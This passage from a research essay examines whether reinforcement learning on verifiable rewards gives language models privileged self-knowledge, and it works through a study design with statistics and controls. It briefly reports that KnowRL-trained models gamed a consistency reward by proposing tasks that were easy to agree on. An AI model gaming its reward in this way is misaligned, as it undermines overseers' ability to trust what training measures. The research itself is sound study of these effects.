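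Adding examples with replaced activations to the training largely solved this problem and also improved reports on unfamiliar kinds of text. The introspection fine-tuning experiment has the opposite weakness, because every test involved an injection. Tang and colleagues point out that a model can pass such tests without being able to report its ordinary activations. A convincing positive control needs tests on both injected and ordinary activations.

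### Predicting one's own accuracy

A model's forecasts of its own success concern ordinary behavior, so testing them avoids the artificial conditions of concept injection. Yax and colleagues trained models to forecast their own accuracy. The correlation between forecast and actual accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 afterward on topics left out of the training. The improvement is hard to attribute entirely to training, because the untrained models stated their confidence in words, while the researchers read the trained models' confidence from a probe on their activations.

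Away from the training data, the forecasts mostly followed consistency instead, which for a question with M options is

consistency = 1 − H / log M

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options. Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is about 0.88, whether the favored option is right or wrong. If it is wrong, the model's accuracy on the question, meaning the probability it gives to the correct option, is 1%, and a forecast that follows consistency will be far too high.

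On medical and general science questions, the forecasts correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy, by 0.12 on average. On arithmetic, they correlated more strongly with accuracy, by 0.27. The difference seems to come from how familiar the questions were. The arithmetic test used calculations close to those in training, whereas the other tests covered new subjects such as ophthalmology. When models trained on arithmetic forecast their accuracy on medical or science questions, their forecasts also switched to following consistency.

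The models learned to follow consistency early in training, and the skill carried over to every subject. They learned to follow accuracy later, and only for questions like those in the training data. Yax and colleagues compare this later skill to what an outside observer could learn by watching which topics a model gets right. Another model trained on the same record of right and wrong answers might do equally well, so a large improvement on familiar questions could involve very little privileged access.

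*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) supports this suspicion. Across five model families, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, models did not consistently predict their own correctness better than other models predicted it, with or without fine-tuning. A model can thus learn a good deal about its own reliability without gaining any self-advantage. Finding no self-advantage after reasoning training therefore does not show that the training did nothing to improve self-knowledge directly.

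### When training moves the target

In the experiments by Yax and colleagues, the added weights left the network unable to answer questions. The forecasts therefore describe the original model, which stayed the same. The problem is harder when the same model has to forecast its success and do the task, because training it to forecast can change how well it does the task.

Suppose a model can solve 80 of 100 problems and is trained to predict which ones it can solve. It learns to identify exactly those 80, but the training also damages its skills, so it can now solve only 10 of them. Its predictions are 100% accurate for the original model but only 30% accurate for the retrained one, because they are right only about the 10 problems it can still solve and the 20 it never could.

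In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained six models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it themselves or delegate it to a stronger model. They derived the training labels from five attempts at each problem by the untrained model. After supervised fine-tuning on these labels alone, the models kept an average of 33.7% of their original performance in mathematics and 19.9% in science. In one training run that the researchers followed closely, the model's decisions increasingly fit the old labels while its ability declined.

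Reinforcement learning on the same labels avoided the damage. The model wrote out its reasoning and then a decision, earning a reward of +1 if the decision matched the label and −1 otherwise. Average performance on the problems stayed at about 100% of its original level. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics, reinforcement learning raised decision quality (average F1 for the two choices) from 0.51 to 0.80, while supervised fine-tuning on the labels lowered it to 0.41.

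Yang and colleagues could see this difference because they measured each model's abilities again after training. They also checked whether a model solved different problems even though its average stayed the same. After reinforcement learning, 4.5% of the labels changed, slightly less than the 5.4% they expected from sampling noise alone. Any study of reasoning training needs to measure abilities again after training, since the training is meant to change them.

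Another way to handle a target that changes during training is to hold it fixed. Tang and colleagues tried this by switching off the added weights while the model read the text, which kept the neuron's activation as it had been before training. The reports remained accurate on natural text, but they no longer followed the activation when it was replaced, even in the early layers where the ordinary method had partly worked. The model apparently had to change how it processed the text in order to report on that processing. Holding the target fixed can therefore prevent the self-knowledge a researcher wants to study.

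The models trained by reinforcement learning are also a useful positive control because the researchers measured capability. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics raised its F1 on 722 Python problems from 0.36 to 0.64, although Python was outside the training. Its success rate on the problems barely changed, from 56% to 58%. Part of the F1 gain came from delegating some problems, which the untrained model never did. Delegating the same share at random would have scored about 0.46. The rest of the gain required the model to choose the right problems to delegate.

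Those decisions reflected more than the general difficulty of the problems. Yang and colleagues compared each model's decisions with its own success rate on every problem and with that of OLMoE, an unrelated model. After controlling for OLMoE's success rate, the decisions still correlated with the model's own success rate at 0.22 to 0.32. After controlling for the model's own rate, they correlated with OLMoE's at 0.09 at most. This comes close to testing self-advantage, but a closely related Qwen model would have been a stricter comparison than OLMoE. The researchers also did not train another model on the same labels to see whether it could predict them equally well.

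*KnowRL* shows a danger of rewarding self-knowledge without checking it against behavior. The model proposes tasks and judges eight times whether it could do each one, and the reward is the share of judgments that agree with the majority. A model that is consistently wrong about a task still earns the full reward. During training, models began to propose tasks that were easy to agree on, and the researchers had to filter these out. Scores on a separate test of recognizing unanswerable questions rose by 6 to 7 points, but the paper reports no general capability benchmark.

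### Marks of a targeted gain

These experiments suggest that one sign of a targeted gain after reasoning training is self-knowledge rising while general capability stays flat. That pattern is evidence against general capability as the cause, but not against a change in how the model reports what it knows. For example, removing Gemma's refusal direction could raise detection by 53 points without making the model more capable or better informed about itself.

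Growth in self-advantage is harder to explain by general skill or exposure to text about AI models, because a comparable outside model has both. Greater willingness to talk about inner states should not produce it either, as long as both models have to give a forecast. The comparison depends on a good choice of outside model, and a model's self-knowledge can improve without any growth in self-advantage.

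A targeted gain should also survive later changes in the model's behavior. After reasoning training, a researcher can test for this with the method Binder and colleagues used on GPT-4o, changing the model's behavior through unrelated fine-tuning and checking whether its predictions change to match. The experiments by Tang and colleagues apply the same idea to internal states by replacing activations.

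| Mark | In models trained for self-knowledge | After ordinary reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge rises while capability stays flat | Found by Yang and colleagues, and by Hahami and colleagues with small losses of capability | Partly checked. Yoon and colleagues found better calibration at equal trivia accuracy, but did not match general capability |
| Self-advantage grows | Found by Binder and colleagues for short answers, but not consistently in *Generalized Correctness Models* | Apparently not checked |
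| Predictions follow later changes | Found by Binder and colleagues in GPT-4o, and by Tang and colleagues for internal states | Apparently not checked |

Even finding all of these marks in a reasoning model would not show which feature of its training was responsible. That requires an ablation of reasoning training itself. In the closest example, Li and colleagues added a stage of judging pairs of solutions before mathematics training, but this stage also raised mathematics scores and included no questions about the model itself. Apparently nobody has yet removed a suspected source of self-modeling pressure from RLVR, kept the rest of the training the same, and measured the effect on self-knowledge.

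## A combined study worked through with numbers

One study can combine matched models, cross-prediction and a positive control. The figures in this example are invented, although its accuracies resemble those that Kim and colleagues measured in a small Qwen model. Four models share a base:

- A is the base model.
- B is A after RLVR.
- C is A after distillation from B, which stops once C is about as accurate as B.
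- D is A after training only on self-prediction, and serves as the positive control.

Each model answers 2,000 prompts and separately predicts one property of each answer, as in the experiments by Binder and colleagues. A comparison model of similar accuracy predicts the same property.

| Model | Task accuracy | Predicts itself | Comparison model predicts it | Self-advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
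| A (base) | 62% | 40% | 38% | 2 points |
| B (RLVR) | 75% | 52% | 50% | 2 points |
| C (distilled from B) | 74% | 51% | 49% | 2 points |
| D (self-prediction) | 62% | 55% | 42% | 13 points |

A and D can share a comparison model, such as the base model after light fine-tuning on its own correct answers. B and C can share another, such as a second RLVR run from the same base. B and C should not predict each other, although C would be a suitable comparison model for B in a simpler study. If C were just a poor predictor, B would seem to have a self-advantage that C lacked.

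Both predictors also need the same information. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, some of the models' advantage in explaining their own answers may have come from access to their own reasoning traces. B should not see its earlier chain of thought when predicting unless the comparison model sees it too.

### No change in self-advantage

B predicts itself 12 points better than A does, which looks like a large gain in self-knowledge. But the comparison model's accuracy also rises by 12 points, so the change in self-advantage is

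(52 − 50) − (40 − 38) = 0

This favors general competence as the explanation, and C's scores fit it too. From A to B, self-prediction rises by 12 points and task accuracy by 13, or about 0.9 points of self-prediction for each point of accuracy. C scores one point lower than B on both measures.

B might also have become easier for any model to predict, for example because its answers vary less. To check this, the researcher can have A's comparison model, which has 62% accuracy, predict B. A score near 50% would mean B is more predictable even to a weaker model. A score near 38% would mean the rise came from better predictors.

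The zero would mean little without D, because a test that never detects a self-advantage would also give zero. D has the same task accuracy as A and predicts itself only 3 points better than B does, but its self-advantage is 11 points larger than B's. The test can therefore detect targeted gains of D's size or larger.

D's comparison model must train on the same examples of D's behavior as D did. Otherwise the 13 points could come from information that only D had. Even with equal training, a self-advantage may not appear. *Would this change your answer?* found none, possibly because both predictors were still learning the target's varied habits and had not reached the point where any privileged access could help. It would be sensible to train D first and then choose properties on which it shows a clear self-advantage.

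A penalty for drifting from A's responses on ordinary prompts can limit how much the training changes D's behavior. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) used such a penalty while training models to say how an edit to the prompt would change their answers. The training labels described each model's original behavior, but some of that behavior changed despite the penalty. When the old and new behavior required different explanations, the models' explanations fit the new behavior in 79%, 82% and 63% of cases on three tasks. Without the penalty, explanations fit the old behavior better overall. The researcher should therefore score D against its own current behavior, not A's.

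### A gain specific to B

Suppose instead that the comparison model predicts B correctly only 44% of the time. B's self-advantage is then 8 points, and the change is

(52 − 44) − (40 − 38) = 6

Half of B's 12-point rise is now specific to predicting itself. B's own score is 52% in both versions, so a study without a comparison model could not distinguish the two versions. The result supports a self-specific gain if B resembles its comparison model about as closely as A resembles its own. It does not show that B monitors its own processing because, as *Can LLMs Introspect?* notes, a model can gain this kind of advantage by silently simulating its answer.

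C never received a reward for its own attempts, so it helps show where the gain in self-advantage came from. If C's self-advantage is still 2 points, imitating B's answers raised its accuracy but not its self-advantage. That points to on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own attempts, as the source of the gain. If C's self-advantage is also 8 points, on-policy training isn't necessary, because learning from B's answers was enough. C may have copied B's remarks about itself, or learned a way of solving problems that makes its own answers easier for it to predict.

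RLVR combines the model's own attempts with a reward for correct answers, and training two extra models could help separate the effects of these. One would learn by on-policy distillation, which gives the student feedback on each token of its own responses, as *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) explains. If this model also gains the self-advantage, a reward for correct answers is not necessary to produce it.

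The other model would go through RLVR with random rewards. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) used this control when training a model to reason in Greek. Real rewards cut the share of answers in the wrong format from 24% to 2.5%, while random rewards produced no such improvement. If B's self-advantage grew under random rewards too, the reward for correct answers could not be the cause.

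### Uncertainty from the questions

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent questions:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

It is largest at p = 0.5, where 2,000 questions give about 1.1 points. The change in self-advantage combines four accuracies. If their errors are independent, its standard error is at most

√(4 · 0.25/2,000) ≈ 2.2 points

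A measured change of 6 points then has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7 to 10.3, which excludes zero. A measured change of zero has an interval of about −4.3 to 4.3, so it would not rule out a self-specific gain of 4 points, a third of B's rise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends stating such a bound whenever a test finds no change. This study would detect a true change of 3 points only about 27% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 8,700 questions per condition.

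Using the same questions in all four conditions usually reduces the error, because some questions are easy for every predictor. If the results of any two predictors correlate at 0.5, the standard error falls from 2.2 to 1.6 points. Averaging several sampled predictions per question also reduces the error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates the smallest significant difference between two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. That difference is about 11 points in an ordinary comparison, 8 when the analysis pairs the models' results by question, and 2 to 4 when it also averages several samples per question.

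The calculation assumes the questions are independent. They may not be if a researcher instead writes 400 prompts and asks about five properties of each answer. If the five results for each prompt correlate at 0.5, the standard error rises by a factor of √3, to about 3.9 points, and a change of 6 points is no longer significant. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. Kaplan asks each question in six wordings but treats each question, not each wording, as independent.

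### Variation between training runs

The 2.2 points measure how much the result would vary with new questions for the same four models. They don't include how much B would vary if the researcher trained it again. RLVR involves chance, since the order of the problems and the attempts the model samples affect what it learns.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned a model three times, changing only the random seed, and it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on their Greek benchmark. The standard deviation of 4.4 points was large enough to obscure most of the differences between training recipes that they were trying to explain. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), most standard deviations across three seeds were between one and three points, but one reached 6.9. Reinforcement learning can also be much more stable. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports standard deviations below 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter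 model trained on code, and about 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one.

All of these figures are for task accuracy. Self-advantage might vary less, because a run that happens to make B more predictable raises both predictors' scores. This is a guess, and testing it would require training several copies and measuring how much self-advantage varies among them.

Let τ be the standard deviation of B's self-advantage between runs, and k the number of runs. A cautious estimate of the total standard error is

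√(2.2² + τ²/k)

With τ = 3, the standard error is 3.7 points for a single run and 2.6 for five runs. A change of 6 points is significant only with five runs, and barely, since five runs also give only a rough estimate of τ. Adding questions is no substitute for adding runs, because with unlimited questions and one run, the standard error would still be 3 points, and the researcher would have no way of knowing it.

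B and C both need several runs, and each C should learn from a different B, or all the students will share one teacher's luck. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, gives the number of runs per group needed to detect a difference Δ with 80% power:

runs ≈ 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · τ²/Δ²

Detecting a 6-point difference between B and C with τ = 3 takes about four runs of each, before allowing for noise from the questions. With Verma's run-to-run standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes 16 runs per group, and a 2-point difference takes 99. Small effects of reasoning training on self-knowledge may therefore take too much compute to establish, except in small models.

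### What different results would mean

Self-prediction requires an answer to every question, so it can miss a change in willingness to report. The study needs a second test in which the model can decline to claim anything about itself. For example, the researcher can ask whether removing a hint from the prompt would change the model's answer. Suppose A says "yes" in 20% of the cases where the answer would change and 2% of the cases where it wouldn't, while B says "yes" in 40% and 8%. B correctly says "yes" twice as often, but d′ is about 1.2 for both models, so B is only more willing to say "yes".

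Real models can differ widely in how often they answer "yes". In *Would this change your answer?*, the untrained Qwen3-8B answered "yes" to at least 99% of both the true and the false claims about hints. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B answered "yes" to at most 19% of the true ones.

A forced choice removes the option of declining to answer. The researcher can show the model one true claim and one false claim and ask which is true. For concept injection, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a similar method, in which researchers begin the model's reply with a statement that it has detected a thought and let the model name the thought.

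In the table, changes in self-advantage are relative to A.

| Result | Explanation it favors | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| B: 0, C: 0, D: +11, while B and C predict themselves better | General competence | Whether a weaker model also predicts B better than it predicts A |
| B: +6, C: 0 | On-policy training, possibly through self-modeling pressure | Random rewards, then removal of the suspected source of pressure |
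| B: +6, C: +6 | Imitation, or a method of solving problems that C learned from B | Whether C's predictions fit B's behavior better than its own |
| B: +6, C: +3 | On-policy training and imitation together, in uncertain shares | More runs, since a 3-point difference could be noise |
| B: 0, C: +6 | An effect of fine-tuning on example answers, or a comparison model that resembles C too little | How often each model agrees with the comparison model |
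| B: +6 on number questions, 0 on all others | A narrow skill | New properties and new prompts |
| More "yes" answers to true and false claims, with d′ and forced choices unchanged | Willingness to report | Whether a change of wording has the same effect |
| D: 0 | None, because the test may be unable to detect a self-advantage | Shorter answers, or properties on which models differ more |

The second row is the most favorable result for the hypothesis of self-modeling pressure, but it doesn't identify which feature of RLVR produced the gain. A self-advantage of zero doesn't rule out a direct gain in self-knowledge, because an outside model could match that gain, as happened with models trained to forecast their own accuracy.

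### What to fix in advance

A study like this offers many chances to find a positive result by luck. Ten independent measures, each tested at the 5% level, have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. Kirouane and Petrocheilos registered their targets before starting RLVR. Afterward, their model obeyed requests to think in English 9.1 points more often, but they reported that this fell short of their target.

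The researcher should write down these choices before training B:

- The main measure, here the change in self-advantage from A to B, with the list of properties it averages over and the smallest change that would matter.
- The matching rule for C, such as accuracy within 2 points of B's on the first attempt and a similar limit for many attempts. One set of questions should select C's checkpoint and a fresh set should confirm the match, because selecting on a noisy score can hide a real gap.
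- The exact prompts. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a rigid answer format suppressed detection of injected concepts in Gemma3-27B but not in Qwen3-235B, so a wording chosen late could create a difference between models.
- The reasoning mode and sampling temperature. Verma describes a trained model that beat its base by 16.7 points when it always chose the likeliest next word, but lost by 23.6 points with its thinking mode on.
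- The token budget for answers. A limit of 512 tokens cut off the reasoning of one of Verma's models before it reached an answer, which made the model look broken. With 2,048 tokens, thinking off and stricter answer extraction, it scored 90.5%, one point above its base.
- The exclusions. If B fails to finish 10% of its answers, leaving those out may remove its least predictable behavior. Training runs that go badly also need a rule, since dropping them makes the remaining runs look more consistent than RLVR really is.
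- The number of questions and training runs, and when to stop adding more.

Kaplan's experiments are a good reason to test behavior with reasoning both on and off. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers to questions about its disposition hardly changed until 90% of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, they shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. A study of self-knowledge could similarly miss a change in B if it used only one mode.

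Kaplan also tests the measuring method itself in two ways, and both tests would suit this study. The first compares two independent samples from the same model, which should show no difference. The second uses models trained with known amounts of the effect. For this study, the researcher could train versions of D on 1,000, 5,000 and 30,000 examples and find the smallest gain that the method can detect.

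### What open models allow

Independent researchers can carry out the whole design on small open models. They can use the OLMo 3 base and RL-Zero checkpoints as A and B, and train C and D themselves. But public checkpoints do not include repeated runs of the same RLVR training, so researchers who want several copies of B would have to repeat that training. This would take less compute with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, like the one Kim and colleagues used, though results from such a small model might not hold for large ones.

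C's answers may also be less varied than B's, which would make them easier to guess. Karouzos and colleagues found that the RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, far more than OLMo 3 Think, which, like C, learned from example responses. For each model, the researcher should report the score from always guessing the most common answer.

With closed models, anyone with access can measure how well a released model predicts itself and how well other models predict it. These measurements cover B but not A, so they cannot show a change. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on self-prediction through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, so outsiders can also train a model like D, but it starts from the released model instead of the base. Only the developer has the checkpoint from just before RLVR and the attempts that earned rewards during it, and only the developer can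 repeat the run with random rewards. A developer could do the study internally and publish only the prediction scores, task accuracies and error estimates.
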